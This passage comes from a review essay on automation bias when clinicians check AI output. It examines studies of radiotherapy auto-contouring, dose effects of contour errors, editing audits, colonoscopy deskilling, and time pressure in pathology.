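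Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023), in *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, found a bias but little sign that it mattered. They studied the first 30 patients at their hospital whose planners used a new program to outline organs on pelvic MRI. The planners left unedited 95% to 96% of the slices showing the tops of the thigh bones, 68% of those showing the rectum and 60% of those showing the bladder.

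An unedited slice may have needed no editing. The evidence for bias comes from comparing rectum outlines made before and after planners began editing the software's version. In 20 earlier patients, the software's outlines had a median Dice of 0.87 against outlines made without the software. Once planners started from the software's outlines, their final versions had a median Dice of 0.98 against them. The planners were evidently accepting outlines that differed from what they would have drawn themselves.

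An experienced planner then checked the final outlines for errors that could affect the treatment. Four slices, in two patients, had errors with a low chance of affecting it, and none had errors with a moderate or high chance. Three experts also outlined the organs of ten patients treated before the change and ten treated after it. Agreement between the clinical outlines and the experts' fell slightly for the rectum, from 0.88 to 0.85, and rose slightly for the other organs. Differences in the maximum dose to the bladder and rectum were small on average.

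This is reassuring about ordinary errors on organs that are fairly easy to see, but it is much weaker evidence about rare errors. If the planner reviewed all 30 patients and found no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 10%. The planner was also reviewing outlines that others had already finished, and may have been inclined to accept them too.

### Which errors change the radiation dose?

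The Royal College of Radiologists tells reviewers to edit only where the change would affect the treatment plan. That saves time, but reviewers must predict how editing an outline will change the dose.

Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor*, used 54 altered outlines of brain tumour targets to compare three radiation oncologists with a program trained to predict radiation doses. They made a treatment plan for each outline, so they knew how the change affected the dose. The program was better than the oncologists at recognising the harmful changes.

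Kamath's *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison on Contour Corrections* also summarises an extended 2025 study by Willmann and colleagues. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists judged whether each of 54 changes would make the dose to nearby healthy organs better, worse or no different. They wrongly expected harm from 46% of the changes that made no difference, and none of them recognised the changes that were improvements. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.33 to 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

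These clinicians worried too much about changes, whereas the physicians in the bladder study changed too little. Both can be true, because clinicians who can't tell which errors matter may spend time on harmless ones and leave harmful ones partly corrected. However, the survey asked only about healthy organs, and a change that makes no difference to those organs could still leave part of the tumour with too little radiation.

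Clinicians also disagree about finished treatment plans. In *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022), three head and neck oncologists looked for organs that a plan should have protected better. For 83% of the flagged organs, only one of the three raised a concern.

Many outline errors turn out to be harmless. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale dose evaluation of deep learning organ contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, found that automatic organ outlines had a minimal effect on the dose for the median patient. But review is meant to protect the patients whose results are far from the median. *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* describes ten studies of how differences in target outlines affected the dose to healthy organs, eight of which found a significant effect.

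The bladder study gives an idea of how incomplete correction affects the radiation dose. Radiotherapy teams add a safety margin around the target, and a wide enough margin will cover a misplaced edge. Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to the small strips of tissue that belonged in the target but lay outside the outline. With a 3 mm margin around the worse program's unedited outlines, 38% of the strips got less than 95% of the intended dose. After the physicians' corrections, this fell to 23%. Widening the margin reduced it further, to 15% at 5 mm and 8% at 7 mm. There were only 13 strips, so each one accounts for about eight percentage points. A wider margin also means treating more healthy tissue, which adjusting the target at every session is meant to reduce.

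Dose calculations can also hide an error. Arjmandi and colleagues made a treatment plan for the expert consensus outline and found that the plan covered the edited outlines better than the hand-drawn ones, even though the edited ones were less accurate. The software had drawn the middle of the prostate too small, and a small outline fits easily inside the treated area. If a hospital had planned the treatment on that small outline, the part of the prostate outside it might have received too little radiation.

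The researchers then made a new plan for each outline, and all the plans met the hospital's standards. But they seem to have measured the dose to the same outline each plan was made for, so a plan could meet the standards even if its outline was wrong. It would be more useful to plan on the edited outline and measure the dose to the consensus outline.

### Stray regions in brain tumour targets

False regions away from the target are simple to delete but can do a lot of harm if nobody deletes them. Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues studied them in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, in *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans* (2022). They ran six versions of a segmentation model on scans of 20 patients, the sixth of which combined the other five by majority vote. Each version marked the tumour and the swelling around it.

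The results contained 1,887 stray regions. After the researchers merged the tumour with the swelling and added a 3 mm margin, as they would for treatment, 137 separate regions remained. They were on average 39 mm from the main target and about 1 cm³ in size. Nearly half of the 120 final targets had at least one of these regions.

Some of the 1,750 regions that disappeared were probably harmless, such as a stray piece of tumour inside the swelling. Others may have merged with the main target when the margin closed the gap between them. A reviewer could have deleted a separate false region, but now has to trim a bulge in the outline, which makes anchoring possible again.

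Planning software is designed to irradiate the whole target, including any stray region. In experiments with artificial regions, the software ignored those smaller than about 10 mm³. Larger ones caused it to send radiation through the healthy brain between them and the tumour, and this effect tended to grow with the region's size and distance from the tumour. Poel and colleagues also removed sizeable stray regions from five of the automatic targets. The share of the dose distribution that agreed with the plan based on an expert's outline rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

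They think that a person inspecting the target would probably notice such regions, and that someone planning the treatment by hand would have another chance to notice them. That seems plausible for a 1 cm³ island nearly 4 cm from the tumour, but they did not test it with reviewers. There is also no second chance if software plans the treatment.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Studies of edited outlines often measure how closely clinicians agree with one another. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 such studies and found that clinicians nearly always agreed more when they edited the software's outlines than when they drew their own. In one study, the Dice score for the nerves running from the neck to the left arm rose from 0.33 to 0.89.

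Such an improvement could mean that the software showed everyone where the nerves were, or that everyone left the same outline mostly alone. An invented example shows how anchoring can produce agreement. Five clinicians drawing an edge by hand place it at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 mm from its true position. Their average error is zero, but they are spread over 8 mm. Suppose they instead all start from a software outline that is 10 mm too far out, and each moves it 30% of the way towards where they would have drawn it. The edges end up at 5.8, 6.4, 7.0, 7.6 and 8.2 mm. The spread shrinks to 2.4 mm, but the average error grows to 7 mm.

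Arjmandi and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. When the two oncologists edited the software's prostate outlines, their Dice score with each other rose from 0.78 to 0.89, but their scores against the expert consensus, 0.80 and 0.81, were lower than when they outlined by hand. Darby and colleagues warn that agreement may reflect shared errors, and they found that Arjmandi's was the only one of the 25 studies to assess automation bias explicitly.

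Reviewers are most likely to share an error when the software makes the same mistake in every patient. *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy* (Åström, Sibolt et al., 2024) found that AI consistently drew the bladder target too small, and that the radiotherapy technicians who edited its outlines differed little from one another. Their agreement alone doesn't show whether they enlarged the target enough.

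Regular users can have trouble recognising systematic errors. In a study in the *Abstract Book PART I* (2026) of ESTRO, Europe's main radiotherapy society, ten people who routinely used an AI contouring model sorted its unedited outlines into categories. They recognised 65% of the large random errors but only 50% of the systematic ones. They recognised 83% of systematic errors for the spinal cord, where staff had been trained about the model's bias, but only 17% for the parotid, a salivary gland that the training had not covered. The two structures differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap.

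### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these results depend on someone's judgement of where the edge belongs, and experts often disagree. In *Technology assessment of automated atlas based segmentation in prostate bed contouring*, specialists judged outlines of the pelvis without knowing where they came from. They accepted 78% of the outlines drawn by people and 96% of those that combined several experts' versions. They recognised their own outlines 56% of the time. Since specialists did not accept about a fifth of the outlines drawn by people, some of their changes to the software's outlines are probably differences of opinion too, and not all of them should be counted as corrected errors.

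Combining several experts' outlines gives a better reference standard if the experts worked independently. If they all edited the same software outline, the consensus keeps part of that outline's error. In the bladder study, a 10 mm error in the software outline left the average physician's outline about 7 mm off and the consensus about 6.2 mm off. Measured against that consensus, the software would seem to be off by only 3.8 mm and the physician by 0.8 mm, so the physician would appear to have removed 79% of the error instead of 30%.

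Casati and colleagues used this kind of reference to measure agreement. They compared the edited outlines with a consensus of the edited outlines, and the hand-drawn ones with a consensus of the hand-drawn ones. They rightly say that the scores have no absolute meaning. The scores show that editing made the oncologists more consistent, but not whether it made them more accurate.

The knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on the choice of standard. The high-school students looked for arthritis with and without the AI's help, in sessions four weeks apart. The researchers then scored the same decisions in two ways.

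| Reference standard | Images scored | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from a public collection | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Panel of one radiologist and two trainees | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | No |

The second row leaves out the 23 images that the panel had found too ambiguous to classify, which accounted for most of the apparent benefit. Measured against the public labels, seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on those 23 images and by 2.5 points on the rest. The AI had been trained on labels from the same public collection, so the students may have learned from it how ambiguous knees are labelled in that collection rather than how to recognise arthritis.

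Removing the doubtful images made the test easier, so the higher scores in the second row don't mean that the students were better than the public labels implied. Of the remaining 27 knees, 21 had arthritis, so anyone who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 78%. The second row also doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the AI, and some of the researchers' other analyses found a small, statistically significant one.

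The panel may not have been right either. Before its members discussed the images, their agreement on the five-grade arthritis scale was only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also tended to give higher grades than those in the public collection. The experiment shows that the apparent benefit of AI depends on which standard is used, but it doesn't show which standard is better.

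That conclusion doesn't depend on the students' lack of expertise, since the choice of labels could also affect a study of radiologists. But we can't infer from the students' results how much clinicians would gain from the AI or how often they would follow its mistakes, because the students had no medical training to help them reject a wrong answer and no patient depended on their decisions. They also chose between two diagnoses, so the experiment didn't measure how far a clinician would move a misplaced edge in a segmentation.

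## Do expertise and vigilance hold up in routine use?

Most of the experiments described so far took reviewers a few hours, and the researchers made sure there were plenty of errors to find. A radiotherapy department may use the same contouring software every day for years. Its staff learn how the software tends to err, which should help them catch its mistakes. But they also see it get thousands of contours right, and may start approving them with little checking.

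Hospitals can check for this in their own records, which usually hold both the software's original contour and the version that staff approved.

### Staff edit less over time

In *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025) compared the software's contours with the approved ones for 1,255 patients at a London hospital trust over 18 months. The contours showed organs that radiotherapy should spare, and about 40 staff edited them. The average surface Dice between the two versions, with a 3 mm tolerance, rose from 0.87 to 0.97. The share of contours that staff approved unchanged rose from 21.5% to 40%.

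Some of this was deliberate. The department changed its rules for outlining the top of the thigh bone to match the software's. It also set the software to draw the spinal cord 1 mm wider, and the company improved how the software drew part of the heart. When Mason and colleagues left out these three structures, surface Dice was similar throughout, but the unedited share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

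In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues report a similar pattern at a cancer centre in Cyprus. They compared how four radiographers edited contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024 with figures from commissioning, the testing a department does before it starts using a product. In routine use, the radiographers changed the contours less for 13 of 14 structures. Three of the four corrected the brain contour less than at commissioning, while the fourth corrected it about as much.

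That comparison may exaggerate the change. The commissioning figures come from an earlier evaluation of five commercial systems. If clinicians drew their outlines from scratch in that evaluation, those outlines would differ from the software's more than edited outlines do, even if clinicians are just as careful in routine use.

### Complacency, better software or good judgement?

Staff may edit less because they have become complacent, because the software has improved, or because they have learned which edits don't matter. The London staff mostly gave the last explanation. They said they had stopped adjusting contours where changes would not affect the treatment plan, and that the department's practice had become more standardised because the software followed the guidelines closely. Mason and colleagues think the decline in editing was probably due to a mixture of automation bias and conscious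 decisions.

Their figures fit the staff's account fairly well. A 2 mm adjustment counts as an edit but hardly affects surface Dice at a 3 mm tolerance. If the unedited share rises while surface Dice stays the same, staff have probably stopped making small edits rather than large ones. Small edits may be unnecessary in many cases. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* reports no difference in dose to the target or the nearby organs between plans based on edited and unedited organ contours.

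Rare serious errors barely affect an average, however. Suppose one contour in 100 is so bad that correcting it gives a surface Dice of 0.5. If staff stopped correcting these contours, each would score a perfect 1, and the average would rise by only 0.005. This kind of audit also cannot detect an error that everyone missed, because an unchanged contour always scores 1. Mason and colleagues used low scores to find unusual cases, such as a patient with transplanted kidneys. In every case they list, staff had corrected the contour or the problem was harmless. This is reassuring about those patients, but the search could only find contours that somebody had changed.

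The mix of patients also changed after about six months, when the department moved simple prostate cases to different software and they dropped out of the audit. Staff rarely left the bladder or rectum unedited (15% and 10% of the time), so losing these patients would by itself have raised the overall unedited share. But this change can't explain the early part of the rise, which came after the first two months.

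Better software is a less convincing explanation in Cyprus, because an improved program should have given all four radiographers less to correct, but one of them edited the brain segmentation as much as before.

To tell the explanations apart, a department would need someone who had not seen the software's outlines to draw their own for a random sample of patients, both early and late in the software's use. It would also need to plant errors in the software's outlines at both times.

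| Reason for less editing | Errors in the software's contours | Errors in the approved contours | Planted serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Fewer | Fewer, or no change | No change |
| Staff skip harmless edits | No change | More, but only where they don't affect the dose | No change |
| Complacency | No change | More, including where they affect the dose | Fewer |

Neither audit included these measurements.

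### Feedback and the right amount of editing

Doolan and colleagues showed the radiographers their interim results in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one radiographer began editing more, and their average surface Dice fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in automation bias. Software improvements can't explain such a sudden increase, so the radiographer had probably been leaving alone things they could have changed.

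It is less clear whether the edits were needed. A surface Dice of 0.66 means about a third of the surface moved by more than the tolerance. Someone who learns that they edit less than their colleagues may start moving edges that were fine. The result also comes from one person over ten days, and two of the researchers work for Inpictura, the company behind the monitoring software.

More editing does not always produce better contours. *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use* (Simões, van der Velden and colleagues, presented at ESTRO's 2026 congress) studied five radiotherapy technologists who had edited contours for 195 head and neck patients in Amsterdam. For each technologist and each of four structures, the researchers chose the contours with the least, the median and the most editing. All five then judged whether these contours were acceptable, without knowing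 who had edited them.

One technologist edited the left parotid gland significantly less than the others did. On average, colleagues accepted only 2.2 of that person's three parotid contours, the lowest score for that structure. Another edited the mouth more extensively than the others and also scored 2.2. A third, whose edits to another salivary gland varied greatly from place to place, received the lowest scores of all, averaging 1.8. The best-rated technologist scored between 2.8 and 3.0 on every structure.

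There were only three contours per person for each structure, and colleagues who share a bad habit may not notice it in one another. Still, a department can use editing records to find staff who work differently from the rest, then check their contours to see who is right. Mason and colleagues could not separate their results by person, so a few complacent editors among the 40 might have gone unnoticed. They mention an earlier audit, also led by Nealon, in which one member of staff edited differently from the others.

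### When failures are rare

Even a conscientious reviewer may struggle to catch rare errors. In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom (2024) measured how often one product fails badly. They ran it on scans of 500 people with head and neck cancer and compared its contours of the brainstem, jawbone and two parotid glands with contours drawn by experts. They counted a contour as a gross failure if its Dice score was more than three standard deviations below the average for 50 earlier patients.

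Of the 2,000 contours, 44 fell below that limit, but in 20 of these the human's contour was at fault. The other 24, or 1.2% of the total, were gross failures by the software. This rate ranged from 0.4% for the brainstem to 2.2% for the jawbone.

Suppose a reviewer checks these four organs in five patients a week, 46 weeks a year. That makes 230 patients and 920 contours, of which about 11, or one in 83, would be gross failures. The reviewer would see a failed brainstem contour less than once a year on average (230 × 0.004 = 0.92). The chance of going a year without seeing one is 0.996²³⁰, or about 40%.

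A reviewer who sees a failure every few weeks has less reason to be suspicious than the readers in Dratsch's mammography experiment, and fewer chances to learn what failures look like. The department also gets little data on how well the reviewer catches failures. If the reviewer catches 9 of the year's 11 failures, the observed correction rate is 82%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 98%. The department will know about the other two failures only if someone else finds them.

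Temple and Rowbottom therefore argue that departments should use targeted checks instead of having an expert inspect every contour, provided that the automated checks are accurate enough. Their data suggest targeting unusual scans, which accounted for 22 of the 24 failures. Fifteen of these failures were caused by unusual anatomy, often after surgery, four by streaks from dental work, and three by the patient's position. In one case, the software had included a metal plate as part of the jawbone.

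Targeting would also let reviewers see failures more often. If a department could limit review to a tenth of all contours and still include those 22 failures, the reviewer would find one in about every nine contours instead of one in 83. But Temple and Rowbottom identified the unusual features after they knew which contours had failed, and did not count how many scans with the same features had no failures. If half of all head and neck patients have had surgery or dental work, targeting would save much less effort. It would miss the two unexplained failures. It might also miss smaller errors that still affect treatment, because a brainstem contour counted as a gross failure only if its Dice score was below 0.63.

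An automated check can help select which contours clinicians review. ASTRO's *Advances in Automated Quality Assurance* describes one that researchers tried on contours from a stomach cancer trial. It could find most contouring errors and potentially halve the number of manual reviews, but its false-positive rate was 39%.

Vigilance may be easier to maintain when the software is often wrong. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the output of a lung nodule program with radiologists' reports on 650 routine scans at a Boston hospital. The 18 specialist radiologists had the program's results when they wrote their reports, but disagreed with the program about at least one detail on 546 scans (84%). Another specialist reviewed these disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two.

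Those radiologists were clearly not copying the program. But the reviewing specialist could see the original reports and may have been inclined to agree with them. Nobody rechecked the scans on which the program and the radiologist agreed. The disagreements may also have been less serious than they sound. The researchers classed 340 of the scans as having errors that could affect a patient's care. Their definition generally required nodules to be at least 6 mm, but their examples include missed nodules of 2 mm and 4 mm.

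### Do clinicians lose skill?

Clinicians who get used to AI help may also get worse at working without it. Reviewers must be able to search a scan unaided to find what the software has missed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using polyp detection software in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

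A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the endoscopists' detection rate, which fell by a fifth in three months, without any loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with the software. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not adjust for workload.

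Detection was also only 25.3% with the software on, lower than before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such software may look good in trials partly because using it makes endoscopists worse when they work without it. A change in workload or patients could explain the same figures by lowering detection both with and without the software. The fall was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates. Some of those rates may have been high by chance, in which case they would have tended to fall anyway.

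In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using detection software. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After its removal |
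|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection changed significantly. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. That range is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret because they had well over a year of ordinary practice between the first and last phases, and any improvement from that practice could have hidden a loss.

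The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The studies also counted different things. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change in Poland either. Regular use of the software might make endoscopists miss more tiny adenomas but not more of the larger ones.

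A three-year Japanese study led by Okumura also found no decline in examinations without the software. Henry and East (2026) point out in a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without the software but only 0.7% of those examined with it. They suspect that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial polyps. The researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 47 such cancers, averaging about 2 cm, so differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. Training with the software may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with it later did better on quality measures, though the study included only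 six people.

In a literature review, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. All of this work concerns finding polyps, so it does not show whether clinicians get worse at correcting contours.

### Working against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects pathology experts. The 28 participants, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

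The AI reduced participants' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it also misled some participants about whether a sample contained the 25% of tumour cells that some DNA tests need, which matters for treatment. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI (7%), a participant who had been on the correct side of 25% without AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI corrected a participant who had been on the wrong side. The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among readings in which the AI was wrong.

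These reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, with 19 in each condition. The average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

Participants also relied on the AI more when they were rushed, giving its estimate a weight of about 0.48, compared with 0.41 otherwise. This may have been sensible, because their own estimates were worse under time pressure. If the AI's typical error was 13.6 points and independent of theirs, the bladder study's formula for the most accurate compromise would raise the AI's ideal weight from 0.50 to 0.56, about as much as the actual weight rose. But when the AI is wrong, its error distorts a rushed reviewer's estimate more.

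A ten-second countdown is also quite different from a long list of patients at the end of a shift, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Outside medicine, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes an experiment in which high time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. Missed items rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. If reviewing scans is similar, hurrying may impair the search for unmarked disease more than the rejection of false marks.

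### Seniority and practice at checking

Senior clinicians do better in some studies and worse in others, partly because the studies measure different things.

| Task | Effect of more experience or skill |
|---|---|
| Wrong mammogram categories (Dratsch) | Readers corrected 46% instead of 20% |
| Planted errors on lymphoma scans (Frood) | Consultants named 90%, trainees 57% |
| Misplaced bladder targets (Guberina) | Physicians removed somewhat more of the error, with no further gain after four years |
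| Tumour cell estimates (Rosbach) | Participants relied less on the AI |
| Correct CAD marks on overlooked cancers (Nishikawa) | Radiologists ignored more of them |
| Polyp detector with many false alarms (Chung) | Endoscopists with high detection rates removed more harmless tissue |

Experience seems to make reviewers hold more firmly to their own opinions. In Rosbach's experiment, reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.18 lower among people with over 15 years' experience than among those with under five. Lower reliance helps protect them from wrong suggestions but also leads them to reject some correct ones.

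Expertise doesn't fully protect clinicians from the AI's errors, especially on hard cases. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* describes an experiment in which pathologists, including specialists in the disease, classified liver cancers. On the hardest cases, they were right 76% of the time when working alone. With the software, they were right 95% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. On easier cases, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. Some of the drop when the software was wrong may have occurred because it tended to fail on cases the pathologists would have got wrong anyway.

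General experience also differs from practice at checking a particular program's output. The physicists in the hazard tests were qualified, but judging treatment areas was not their job, and they missed the gaps in the contour. In the ESTRO study, even routine users of a contouring model failed to recognise most of the systematic errors in the parotid gland, which their training had not covered.

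An experiment could separate the effect of seniority from that of familiarity with a program's failures by training a random half of the junior reviewers and a random half of the senior ones on one program's known failures, then planting those failures at a realistic rate. Until someone does this, a department has little reason to assume that its most senior clinician is its best checker. It also can't expect reviewers to learn to spot failures on the job if they may go a year without seeing a failed brainstem contour. Mason and colleagues suggest regular training with examples from the department's own audit, which would show staff in an afternoon failures they might otherwise take several years to encounter.
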